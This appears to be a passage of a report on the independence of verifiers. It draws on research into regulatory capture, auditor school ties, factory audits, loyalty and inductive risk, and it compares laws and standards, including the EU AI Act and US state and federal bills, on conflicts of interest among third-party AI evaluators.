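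Kwak acknowledges that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because people form their beliefs for many reasons. For example, presidents who favoured deregulation had appointed some of these officials, and leading economists supported the policy. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, written when the work was about to appear in a book, Kwak (2013) recalled that the hard part had been distinguishing cultural capture from ordinary ideology.

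A later example comes closer to direct evidence. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, investigated the investment bank Goldman Sachs over a mortgage security called ABACUS. *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016) quotes emails from the investigation. In one, James Kidney, a lawyer who wanted to pursue senior executives, warned against the risk that "we adopt the thinking of those sponsoring these structures". So at least one person inside the agency saw the danger at the time. But Kwak says he can't judge whether the broader case could have succeeded. If it was too weak to win, an agency with no sympathy for bankers might also have dropped it.

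### Auditors and clients from the same university

Researchers can measure schooling more easily than outlook, because universities keep lists of graduates. China suits this research particularly well because at least two individual auditors must sign each listed company's audit report, and public records show where they studied. Social ties also matter a great deal in Chinese business, so any effect is easier to detect there but may be larger than elsewhere.

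Guan, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Do school ties between auditors and client executives influence audit outcomes?*, compared audits in which an auditor and a client executive had attended the same university with audits in which they had not. They concluded that school ties impair audit quality and that auditors and executives exchange favours. CUHK Business School's *Guanxi and Auditing*, which summarises this study and a related one, reports that auditors with school ties to executives were more likely to give a favourable opinion, even when the company was in financial distress. Their clients tended to report inflated earnings and were more likely to correct them downwards later. These auditors also earned higher fees, which CUHK takes as a sign that executives were returning the favour.

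A related study, *Do social ties between external auditors and audit committee members affect audit quality?* by He, Pittman and colleagues, looked at ties between auditors and a company's audit committee, the directors who choose the auditor and oversee the audit. In the ferry example, the surveyor would have gone to school with the person the owner appointed to supervise the survey, rather than with the maker's engineer. The study estimates that such a tie made a modified opinion, in which the auditor does not give the accounts a clean bill of health, about 33% less likely. If 6% of companies would normally receive a modified opinion, the tie would reduce that to 4%.

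The effect was generally concentrated among closer ties. It was stronger when the connected director chaired the committee or had a background in accounting, or when the director and auditor came from the same department. In the published version of the study, He and colleagues also counted past employment and bonds between professors and their former students.

More recent data support the same conclusion. Wang, Chen and Zhang, in *Do Alumni Relationships between Executive Directors and Auditors Matter for Financial Reporting Quality*, studied Chinese listed companies from 2009 to 2019 and found that companies managed their earnings more when an auditor and an executive director had attended the same university. However, a study in South Korea by Kwon and Yi, cited by He and colleagues, found that social ties between auditors and chief executives were associated with better-quality accruals,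 the entries for income and costs that a company records before any cash changes hands. Accruals depend heavily on management's estimates, so they are a common place to look for distortion. A tie that harms audits in one country may therefore be harmless or even useful in another.

School ties between auditors and executives in China did less harm when the audit firm was large or was based far from the client, according to CUHK Business School. Large firms presumably have better methods and more reputation to lose, and distance gives old classmates fewer chances to meet.

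### Telling bias from better information

An auditor who knows an executive from university might issue fewer warnings because old classmates may speak more frankly, so the auditor learns that a suspicious transaction was innocent and rightly lets it pass. Favouritism would also reduce the number of warnings, so researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the count alone.

Later corrections to companies' accounts can show whether auditors with ties to their clients issue fewer warnings because they are better informed or because they are lenient. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 companies have misstated their accounts. Auditors without ties issue 90 warnings, of which 60 are deserved, so they pass 40 misstated accounts. Auditors with ties, examining similar companies, issue 60 warnings. If better information lets them avoid the 30 false alarms, they still pass 40 misstated accounts.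 If they are lenient with everyone, perhaps 40 of their warnings are deserved and they pass 60 misstated accounts, so more clients will have to correct their accounts later.

He and colleagues set out both possibilities in advance and used this kind of test, checking whether companies later restated their earnings and whether regulators punished them for irregularities. Both measures and the companies' market values supported the bias explanation. Guan and colleagues' finding on downward corrections points in the same direction. These results are much better evidence than the opinions alone.

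The test still has a weakness, because nobody assigned these auditors at random. A company with something to hide may look for an auditor who went to university with one of its directors. Its accounts would then need more corrections even if the auditor did the job as well as anyone could. Restatements also cover only errors that somebody finds. A stronger study would assign auditors to companies at random and have a second team check the accounts afterwards, as researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

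The Chinese studies of school ties mostly concern the personal bond between people who attended the same university. They hardly test whether people with the same training overlook the same errors. An auditor and a director from the same department may have learned the same methods, but they are also more likely to know each other, and the data don't separate the effect of shared training from that of personal acquaintance.

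### What training does for factory inspectors

A study of factory inspections has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried them out between 2004 and 2009 for brands checking whether their suppliers obeyed rules on matters such as child labour, wages, working hours and safety. Workers' lives can depend on such audits. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped behind locked exits, weeks after auditors had certified it under a respected labour standard.

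The auditing company chose its teams mainly by language and availability, and each team needed a qualified lead auditor. As far as the researchers could tell, the company did not match strict auditors with bad factories. The researchers also compared each factory with itself at different audits, which removes the effect of lasting differences between factories, and they adjusted for factories' tendency to improve from one audit to the next. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

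| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| Each additional auditing course that the best-trained member had taken | 0.14 more |
| Someone on the team had a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| More of the team had taken the brand's own training | No clear difference |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 0.35 more |
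| Mixed team, compared with all-male | Nearly 0.5 more |
| The factory or its agent paid, compared with the brand | 0.6 fewer |

Training in auditing was clearly associated with more recorded violations. The courses covered skills such as interpreting national labour laws and spotting a falsified payroll. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses recorded about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. General education made no clear difference, but only 13% of teams included anyone with a master's degree, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

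Experienced auditors recorded more violations too, but each extra year added less, and the rounded estimates imply that the number stops rising after around nine years with the company. Auditors learn over time, for example, how to recognise that a factory employs children even when none are there on the day. One possible reason for the levelling off is that experienced auditors trust their own judgement and let minor breaches go, while new ones cite everything.

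The result for returning auditors concerns culture more than education. Auditors who return to a factory may look again at what they noticed last time, or may have become friendly with its managers. The difference was only about 4%, half as large as the difference associated with who paid. Few managers at auditing firms worried about sending the same person back, and several said it saved time. Short and colleagues recommend rotating auditors regularly.

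The results do not show why returning auditors recorded fewer violations. Nobody reinspected the factories to check the counts, so returning auditors may have missed real problems or correctly recognised that something was not a violation. The effect of training is uncertain for the same reason, since well-trained auditors could in principle record more false violations as well as more true ones. The way the company chose its teams makes it fairly likely that the auditors' characteristics affected the count, but the study has no evidence like the later restatements in China to show which auditors' counts were more accurate.

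### Shared training is also competence

A reasonable objection is that verifiers should have the same training as the developer's engineers. Someone who has never studied neural networks will struggle to check one, and may waste time reporting faults in features that work. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, respondents rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification of AI.

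The objection is right about competence, and the factory audits support it. But those auditors learned to inspect factories from an auditing company, not from factory managers, and training from the brands made no clear difference. The study therefore supports training verifiers well, but not training them alongside the people they check.

A verifier who understands the developer's methods can also know others. The best evidence that this helps comes from calculations based on the railway signalling experiment, in which pairs with different training missed fewer faults than pairs with the same training. Several of Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistake because they did not know the same piece of numerical analysis, which illustrates the risk of a shared gap in knowledge.

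Different universities therefore do not guarantee different training, since their engineers may have used the same textbook. Graduates of the same department may also have specialised in quite different things. An owner checking for an educational tie should ask what methods the surveyor learned and which of the maker's methods the surveyor would also have chosen. The name of the university is mainly useful for finding personal bonds.

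### Adding people who notice different things

The factory study's results by auditors' gender suggest how a different background can bring in evidence. Interviewees told Short and colleagues that factories tend to have female workers and male managers, and that the workers speak more openly to female auditors. All-male teams may therefore have heard less. Mixed teams did not do measurably better than all-female ones, so the benefit may have come from having women on the team rather than from variety itself. For a ferry, the equivalent would be a surveyor who paddles, or at least knows canoeists to ask.

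Kwak suggests drawing regulators from a wider range of backgrounds and appointing internal devil's advocates. He also cites an experiment in which people played the two sides in a lawsuit. Listing the weaknesses of their own case removed their bias towards their own side. A surveyor could likewise write down the best argument that the ferry is unsafe before signing the certificate. This is easy to do, but a surveyor who has never thought about canoes will not think of them just because a form has a space for objections.

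Outside critics supply ideas that insiders lack, but insiders may not welcome the criticism. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan argued at the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that recent changes in finance were making the system less stable. Senior figures criticised him strongly, and the Federal Reserve did not change its policy. Inviting someone with a different view achieves little if the decision-makers share one outlook and can ignore the guest. A devil's advocate on a survey team would have more effect if they had the power to add tests to the plan.

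### How much AI evaluators share with AI developers

Kalkar and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, report that the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of leading AI companies and the evaluators those companies hire. They also cite 2026 work by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, which describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between many evaluators and company employees. The two groups often share professional and social networks and have similar ideas about the risks of AI. Bogen and colleagues fear a "monoculture" that would weaken scrutiny.

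An August commentary in Fortune (2026) said that most expertise in the safety of advanced AI is inside the companies building it. Torchbearer Community, a campaign group, describes the culture and people of evaluators and AI companies as intertwined, though the group is itself a critic of current evaluations.

These accounts are all testimony and argument, and none includes a headcount. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how many evaluators used to work for a developer, trained with its staff or belong to the same social circles, or to have compared their findings with those of evaluators without such ties. The overlap is quite believable, since few people know how to test the most advanced models and many of those people work for developers, but its effect on findings is unknown.

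Research on other industries gives some reason for concern. Kwak lists conditions that should make cultural capture more important:

- close similarity between regulators and the industry's representatives
- an industry with an appealing social purpose
- high social, cultural or intellectual status for the industry
- many social connections between the two sides
- technically complex questions with no clear answer about who benefits

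AI evaluation seems to meet most of them. Evaluators who work inside a laboratory for weeks resemble the bank supervisors whose offices were in the bank. They have good reasons to be there, but they will eat lunch with the people they evaluate and pick up their vocabulary and some of their sense of what is normal.

Evidence on shared careers is less one-sided. In a review by He and colleagues, several American studies found that audits were worse when a client's executives had previously worked for its audit firm. Other studies found no harm, and some found that such moves may improve audits. Companies with former auditors on their audit committees had fewer weaknesses in their internal controls, perhaps because those members knew what to look for. An evaluator who used to train models may similarly know where a laboratory's tests are inadequate. Excluding everyone with such experience would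 remove the tie, but also a good deal of skill.

New demand for evaluators could increase the overlap at first. According to the commentary in *Fortune*, the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress that would require independent verification, would attract engineers, security researchers and auditors to a new profession. But AI companies have trained most of the people who can start work immediately. Kalkar and colleagues therefore recommend public investment in training, and teams that combine technical staff with people who know the places where an AI system will operate. For example, they cite a proposal that disabled people and disability rights advocates should help to look for accessibility flaws.

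They also propose testing evaluators' skills independently, as forensic laboratories test their analysts, because forensic science found that expertise and good intentions were not enough to prevent bias. Such tests could also provide the missing evidence about career ties. An examiner would give the same flawed model to evaluators who had worked for AI developers and evaluators who had not, and ask each to list the flaws and rate their seriousness. If the former employees found more flaws, their experience would be an advantage. If they found the same flaws but consistently rated them as less serious, the examiner would have grounds to suspect a shared outlook, and could ask people harmed by similar flaws which group's ratings were more accurate.

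## Ethical ties: loyalty, obligation and shared values

A surveyor who has known the ferry's engineers for years may see a fault clearly and still not want to report it. Haugen calls this kind of tie "ethical/moral attachments", a phrase with at least three plausible meanings. The surveyor may be loyal to people at the maker. The surveyor may feel obliged to the maker for a past favour, such as an invitation aboard months before anyone else. Or the surveyor may agree with the maker about which risks are acceptable, for example that cheap ferries to the islands justify a rare collision with a canoe.

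Loyalty, obligation and shared values don't depend on money. A surveyor who retires tomorrow has nothing more to gain from the maker but may still feel loyal or grateful. A surveyor and a maker can also agree about risk without having met.

### How an auditor's judgement shifts

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that most auditors who slant their conclusions don't realise they are doing it. They call this "moral seduction" and illustrate it with a four-year example. In the first year, an auditor accepts an accounting practice that barely stays within the rules. In the second, the client breaks them slightly, and the auditor keeps quiet because objecting would cast doubt on the previous year's decision. In the third, the auditor endorses a clear breach and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth,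 the auditor and client are both covering up what they did.

On the ferry, the decline might begin when the surveyor passes software that recognises a canoe at 190 metres, although the requirement is 200, because the ten-metre shortfall seems too small to matter. An update then lowers the distance to 175 metres, and the surveyor has to explain why 190 was acceptable and 175 is not.

The four-year sequence is a hypothesis about how the audit firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of the energy company Enron. Moore and colleagues did not test it, but they cite better support for some of its steps. In experiments, people with a stake in a conclusion looked for evidence that supported it and were more critical of evidence against it, and other research found similar biases in professional auditors. People also tend to gamble when choosing between a certain loss now and a possible larger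 one later. An auditor faces such a choice, because objecting will certainly upset people they work with every day, whereas their silence may never be exposed.

Another experiment they cite, by Diekmann and colleagues, suggests that assessors are at more risk than verifiers. People were more cautious about favouring themselves when making a proposal than when approving someone else's. A company auditor judges accounts the client has drawn up, much as a surveyor might review the output of the maker's monitor. Surveyors who have to write their own account of a canoe test may hesitate to write a favourable sentence that they would have accepted from the maker.

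Some auditors may knowingly tell clients what they want to hear, but others may believe their own biased assessments. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) compared people's public statements with their private judgements. Affiliation with an interested party influenced both, even when people had clear incentives to be objective, so they seem to have believed what they said. A surveyor's sincere assurance of impartiality is therefore weak evidence. Investigators are also unlikely to find a written admission, because people don't record a bias they don't know they have. At hearings in 2000, members of the US Securities and Exchange Commission looked for an email or memo that would prove deliberate corruption among auditors, which unconscious bias would not have produced.

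To counter gradual decline, Moore and colleagues suggest replacing the audit firm on a fixed schedule, since a new firm has no earlier decisions to defend. They also recommend making auditors answer to people whose expertise they respect and whose views they can't easily guess, because this makes them think more self-critically. Someone who has to justify a decision to an audience with known views tends to drift towards those views. Arthur Andersen had an internal group meant to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled it on Enron, so such a group also needs protection from being overruled.

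One critic, Nelson, thought the evidence did not yet justify reforming auditing and wanted to trust the profession and collect more data first. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (Bazerman, Moore and colleagues, 2006), the same four researchers replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform. The dispute was partly about how harmful it would be to reform needlessly or to fail to reform when it was needed, and more data alone could not settle that.

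### Favours and access

The evidence on obligation comes mainly from medicine. Drug companies offer doctors free samples, meals and travel. Moore and colleagues cite several studies which found that gifts and sponsorship bias doctors, although doctors strenuously deny it. Gratitude for past gifts is hard to separate from hope for future ones, and only gratitude is an ethical tie in the sense used here.

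An AI evaluator given access to a developer's system may hope to be invited back, and may also feel that a harsh report would be a poor return for the staff's help. A guaranteed right of access would remove the need for an invitation and probably reduce the gratitude too, because people feel less indebted for something the other party had to provide.

### Loyalty against fairness

Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) tested loyalty more directly in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*. They asked 142 people to write short essays on why justice matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. The participants then rated how likely they would be to report seven offences, from taking a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing, on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely).

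| Offender | After writing for justice | After writing for loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 5.48 | 5.37 |
| Acquaintance | 5.33 | 4.99 |
| Friend | 4.65 | 3.96 |
| Family member | 4.44 | 3.56 |

The essay made no clear difference to reports about strangers, but it made a substantial difference to reports about friends and family. In a repeat with 151 people, participants were again more willing to report after writing about justice, though the evidence that closeness mattered was weaker. If surveyors are similar, loyalty should do little harm on a first job for an unfamiliar maker, and more harm once they have known the maker's staff for several years.

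These were only statements of intent, so the researchers also ran a test closer to real behaviour. They had 157 online workers write about fairness or loyalty among fellow workers, then showed them shoddy work supposedly done by the previous participant. The workers rated whether that person had broken the rules and whether the researchers should block them from future studies. Those who had written about fairness averaged 4.36 out of 7, compared with 3.72 for those who had written about loyalty. But the previous participant didn't exist, and the workers risked nothing by answering harshly.

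Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, looked for the same pattern in a survey of 42,020 US federal employees. Of those who had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, 1,764 had reported it to someone with authority and 1,312 had told nobody. Each additional point of concern for people outside the organisation, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 1.3 times the odds of reporting. Each additional point of concern about loyalty, on a four-point scale, was associated with odds roughly a tenth lower. The effect of loyalty was only marginally significant after controlling for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost. Employees who had kept quiet may also have found loyalty a more comfortable explanation than fear.

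Whistleblowing is an imperfect model for verification. A surveyor's job is to report faults, and few engineers would call an ordinary finding a betrayal. Studies of whistleblowing therefore apply better when a surveyor has to do something unusual, such as going over a friend's head to the port authority, than when the surveyor only has to fill in a test sheet.

### Loyalty can also reduce cheating

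*Blind loyalty?* (Hildreth, Gino and Bazerman, 2016) reports two experiments in which students who pledged loyalty to their group were less likely to cheat, even though cheating would have helped the group. In the first, 57 students worked in groups of three. Some groups discussed loyalty for ten minutes and signed a pledge of loyalty to each other, while the others discussed globalisation. Each student then solved number puzzles alone and reported their own score, which earned money for the whole group. Of those who had pledged loyalty, 20% overstated their scores, compared with 44% of the others. In a repeat with 63 students, the figures were 15% and 43%.

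Hildreth and colleagues explain that loyalty brings to mind related virtues such as honesty, and that this effect prevails as long as people are unsure what their group needs from them. Competition makes the group's interest obvious, and in their later studies the more loyal participants cheated more when competition was high. On this account, a surveyor's loyalty to the maker might even encourage careful work in a quiet year, but become dangerous when the maker is competing with a rival for a contract. The same danger would apply to loyal verifiers of advanced AI, because its developers are nearly always competing with someone.

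Another team needs to repeat these experiments before anyone relies on the results. The groups were small. In the first experiment, 6 of 30 people cheated in one group and 12 of 27 in the other. One of the three researchers, Francesca Gino, has since faced allegations of data fraud, and Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino’s Research* also mentions retracted papers. According to The Harvard Crimson (2023), six researchers asked 143 academics whether Gino had helped collect the data for 138 joint papers. Their website, Many Co-Authors, publishes the answers without vetting them. None of this shows that the loyalty experiments are wrong.

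Verifiers can also be loyal to people other than the developer. Waytz and colleagues suggest presenting whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty" to society. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) similarly treat the decision to report as partly a choice between loyalties, and suggest that organisations could remind employees of the wider groups they belong to. In a 1984 opinion quoted by Moore and colleagues, the US Supreme Court also held that an auditor "owes ultimate allegiance" to a company's creditors, its stockholders and the investing public. A ferry surveyor could spend a morning with the canoe club before the tests begin, and would then know some of the people at risk, not just the engineers. This might change the surveyor's findings, but that is a guess.

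### How much evidence is enough?

A verifier with no friends at the developer and no debts to it can still favour the developer by agreeing with it about risk. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), by the philosopher Richard Rudner, explains that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so someone has to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk.

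Suppose delaying the ferry needlessly does 1 unit of harm and releasing a faulty ferry does 99. Let p be the chance of a fault. The expected harm is 99 × p from release and 1 × (1 − p) from delay, because delay is needless only if the ferry is sound. Release is therefore justified when 99p is less than 1 − p, that is, when p is below 1%. A verifier who puts the harm of releasing a faulty ferry at 9 instead of 99 will accept any chance of a fault below 10%.

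The difference also affects how much testing each verifier wants. Suppose one ferry in five has a fault that makes it fail to detect a canoe in one run out of five, while a sound ferry always detects it. Each run in which a ferry detects the canoe then lowers the probability that it has the fault.

| Cost of releasing a fault, if a needless delay costs 1 | Chance of a fault must be below | Clean runs needed |
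|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 4 |
| 99 | 1% | 15 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 25 |

After eight clean runs, the first two verifiers in the table agree that the chance of a fault is about 4%, but one signs the certificate and the other asks for seven more runs. Neither has misread a result or given in to pressure, so checking for bias in how they read the evidence would reveal no problem. If the maker also puts the cost of a fault at 9, the more lenient verifier will pass any ferry that the maker honestly considers ready, and can catch only mistakes in the maker's estimate of p.

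The lenient verifier may still take faults seriously. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so someone who rates the harm of a fault at 99 and of a delay at 11 also accepts up to a 10% chance of a fault. People on an island with no other link to a hospital might well consider a delay that harmful.

Verifiers should report the chance of a fault and let someone else decide whether to release the ferry. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made this argument against Rudner in 1956, and Kalkar and colleagues adopt a similar principle for AI, that an evaluator's findings are "evidence, not verdicts". However, Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability still has to decide that the evidence for that figure is good enough.

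Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that such decisions come up throughout a study. In one of her examples, about the toxic chemical dioxin, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver on different occasions disagreed about how many showed tumours. A pathologist has a reason to count borderline slides as showing tumours if they fear missing a cancer risk, and a reason not to if they fear needless regulation.

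A canoe test has borderline cases too. Suppose that in 4 runs out of 20, the ferry's display shows an object for a second and then loses it, and that it detects the canoe in the other 16. The miss rate is 0% if the surveyor counts the four runs as detections and 20% if they count them as misses. A surveyor who reports only the rate has decided for the reader how serious each kind of error is. It would be better to list the four runs separately and give the rate under each reading. The owner and the port authority could also agree on how to weigh the errors, or at least on an acceptable chance of a fault, before anyone sees the results.

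### Can a verifier do without values?

If values affect even how a verifier counts misses, no verifier can be free of values. Haugen partly accepts this, since he grants that a verifier's values influence its decisions and asks only that it favour nobody with a stake in the system.

That condition covers loyalty and obligation better than it covers agreement about risk. The verifier who puts a fault at 9 may have no wish to favour the maker, yet the maker benefits from every early certificate. The condition also does not cover hostility. A surveyor who thinks ferries should always have a human captain favours no investor, but may examine each clean run for flaws and accept each miss without question. This selective scrutiny would make the surveyor too harsh, just as it makes a friendly verifier too lenient.

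A strict verifier isn't necessarily a hostile one. The verifier in the last row of the table wants 25 clean runs because of the value it puts on a life, and it would drop its objection after the twenty-fifth. An opponent who had already decided against the ferry would find a reason to ask for more. A verifier's values can reasonably determine how much evidence it needs, but they shouldn't make the evidence irrelevant.

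### Political and ideological conflicts among AI evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues similarly hold that AI evaluators can have values and views about AI and still be neutral, provided those views don't determine the findings in advance. They warn that commitments can influence what experts notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present it, even unintentionally. They want evaluators to state value judgements openly and record the evidence and decisions behind each finding. They would also let lawmakers decide which risks call for independent evaluation, partly to ease fears that evaluators would impose their own priorities.

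They offer no comparable rule for who should step aside. Disclosure and recusal can deal with financial conflicts, they argue, but political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain. They therefore leave open when, why and how such conflicts sway evaluators, and what could hold evaluators accountable. Unlike shareholdings, beliefs about AI are not recorded in any register. Nearly everyone competent to test an advanced model also has opinions about its dangers, so excluding people with such opinions would leave hardly any evaluators.

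Kalkar and colleagues criticise a draft bill from Anthropic under which, by their account, the government would act only on an imminent catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. They want evaluation to cover more common harms as well, including effects on work, services and accessibility. An evaluator who shares Anthropic's priorities and one who shares theirs could both test the same model honestly and spend most of their time on different things. Kalkar and colleagues also have a stake in the outcome, since two of them run an initiative that develops methods for testing AI in everyday use.

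Some of the missing research would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask evaluators to write down how serious they consider each kind of error, then give them the same test results under different developers' names. If an evaluator's conclusion changed with the name, loyalty or hostility would be a likely reason. If two evaluators disagreed whatever the name, their written views on errors might explain it. The results would have to come from an invented or little-known model, because experienced evaluators could probably recognise a famous one from its answers.

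## Which ties laws and standards test for

A port authority can forbid ferry surveyors to own shares in the maker and check the share register for compliance, but it can hardly forbid them to think like the maker's engineers. People who see independence as control over staff, decisions and money would leave shared thinking out of the rules, because nobody could tell whether a surveyor had complied. People who see independence as a different view of the system would object that such rules ignore the shared thinking that kept anyone from testing the ferry with canoes. Existing rules mostly follow the first view, although a few go further than it requires.

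### Inspectors, ship classifiers and auditors

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies, distinguishes three types of body. A type A body has no part in designing, making, supplying, owning, using or maintaining the things it inspects. A type B body is a separate part of an organisation that does some of these things, and inspects only for that organisation. A type C body may also inspect for outside customers, and must keep inspection apart from its organisation's other work. The ferry maker's test department could qualify as type B or C but not type A. All three types must look for threats to their impartiality, including those from their employees' relationships. The standard's examples of threats include ownership, contracts and shared resources.

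EU Regulation 391/2009 covers the classification societies that inspect ships on behalf of EU states. Shipowners and shipbuilders may not control a society, and a society may not depend substantially on a single company for its revenue. Neither the society nor its surveyors may do this work for an owner they have business, personal or family links with. The ban on business links must mean business other than the survey, since the owner still chooses the society and pays its fee. The Regulation would therefore have allowed the *Erika*'s managers to change societies, but it requires the old society to give the new one the ship's complete history, as the French commission recommended after the sinking.

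In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules for company auditors after the collapse of Enron. An audit firm may not sell certain other services to the companies it audits, such as bookkeeping or designing their financial information systems. A committee of the client's board, rather than its managers, appoints the auditor and sets the fee. The partner who leads an audit must hand it over after five years. Kalkar and colleagues would apply the restriction on selling other services to AI, so that an evaluator could not sell a developer advice on fixing the problems it found.

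Article 31 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for notified bodies, the outside organisations that check some high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. A notified body must be independent of the system's provider, of other companies with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. It may not help to develop or market such systems, or offer consultancy that conflicts with its independence. The rule on competitors is unusual because it guards against a verifier that would gain from a bad result. These requirements have applied since August 2025, but for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, providers may carry out the check themselves.

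### Illinois and California

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. From January 2028, developers of the most advanced models must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its safety requirements if their annual revenue is above $500 million. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the results. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the comparable laws in California and New York do not require independent audits.

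The Act does not define "financial interest". The term clearly covers an audit firm that owns part of a developer, but it is less clear whether it covers an individual auditor's personal shares. The audit report must list any conflicts of interest that the people involved have, which suggests that someone with a conflict may take part if the report discloses it. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Stosz and co-authors proposed stricter conditions for third-party evaluators in 2025, under which anyone who directly owns shares in the evaluated company, or whose immediate family does, should step aside.

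CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that, while the bill was before the legislature, John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, saw nothing in it to stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. Lawmakers then added rules on auditors' qualifications. A representative of TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Much of the auditors' work will be judging whether a developer followed its own published safety framework, which makes them closer to assessors than to verifiers in Haugen's sense. The developer also chooses the auditor, and it publishes the report after making redactions that it must justify.

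California passed two laws in September. The final text of the first, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for recognising independent verification organisations. The agency must consider whether an organisation has any "operational or management dependence" on the party it assesses, and whether it reaches its conclusions free from that party's control. As in Illinois, the assessed party may pay the organisation, but the payment may not depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire these organisations.

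An early draft of the same bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a recognised body had certified its system. This would have made a certificate from a lenient body very valuable. Under the final law, an audit is relevant in court but isn't conclusive.

California's second law has the more detailed independence rules. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law will have to register from January 2029. An auditor may not take a job if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. It also may not audit its own work or assign anyone who had a significant role at the developer in the matter under audit during the previous 12 months.

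Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the developer during an audit. Earlier drafts of the law would also have barred them from joining the developer for a year afterwards. Without that restriction, an auditor who hopes for a job there can take one as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants are exempt from the law's independence rules if they follow those of their own profession.

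### The FRONTIER Act and the White House accord

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to have an annual audit under rules much like those in Illinois. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also need a licensed verification organisation to report on them at least every six months. The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back an adverse one.

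To get a licence, a verifier would have to show its independence "from the artificial intelligence industry". This is broader than independence from one developer, but the bill does not define the phrase. A firm that earns a fifth of its income from each of five AI companies depends entirely on the industry, though little on any one company. Refusing to license such firms might leave few experienced evaluators, while licensing all of them would mean the requirement added little to an ordinary rule on conflicts of interest.

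The bill leaves the details to a new official in the Commerce Department. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for relying so heavily on an office that it creates in a single line of its definitions. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. That would remove most of the threat of liability, which is already a weak deterrent to leniency.

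In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed the bill as introduced but not passed, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows it before a House committee. If it passes, it could displace the Illinois audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, lists SB 315 among the state laws that the bill's pre-emption clause targets.

The earliest deadline comes from a voluntary agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported in September that six companies had signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* names them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, although Political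 Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports further January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. It is unclear how independent the auditors must be, but the standards might specify this.

### The texts against the six ties

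In the table below, "required" means that a law or standard requires verifiers to be separate from developers on the main point of a tie, and "partly" means that it covers only some forms of the tie. A general duty to be objective doesn't count, because nobody can check whether it is met.

| Text | Status | Organisational | Financial | Technological | Cultural | Educational | Ethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
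| ISO/IEC 17020, type A | 2012 edition | Required | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| EU Regulation 391/2009 | In force | Required | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | In force | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Partly |
| EU AI Act, Article 31 | Applies since August 2025 | Required | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by January 2028 | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly |
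| California AB 1405 | Law; registration from January 2029 | Required | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Partly |
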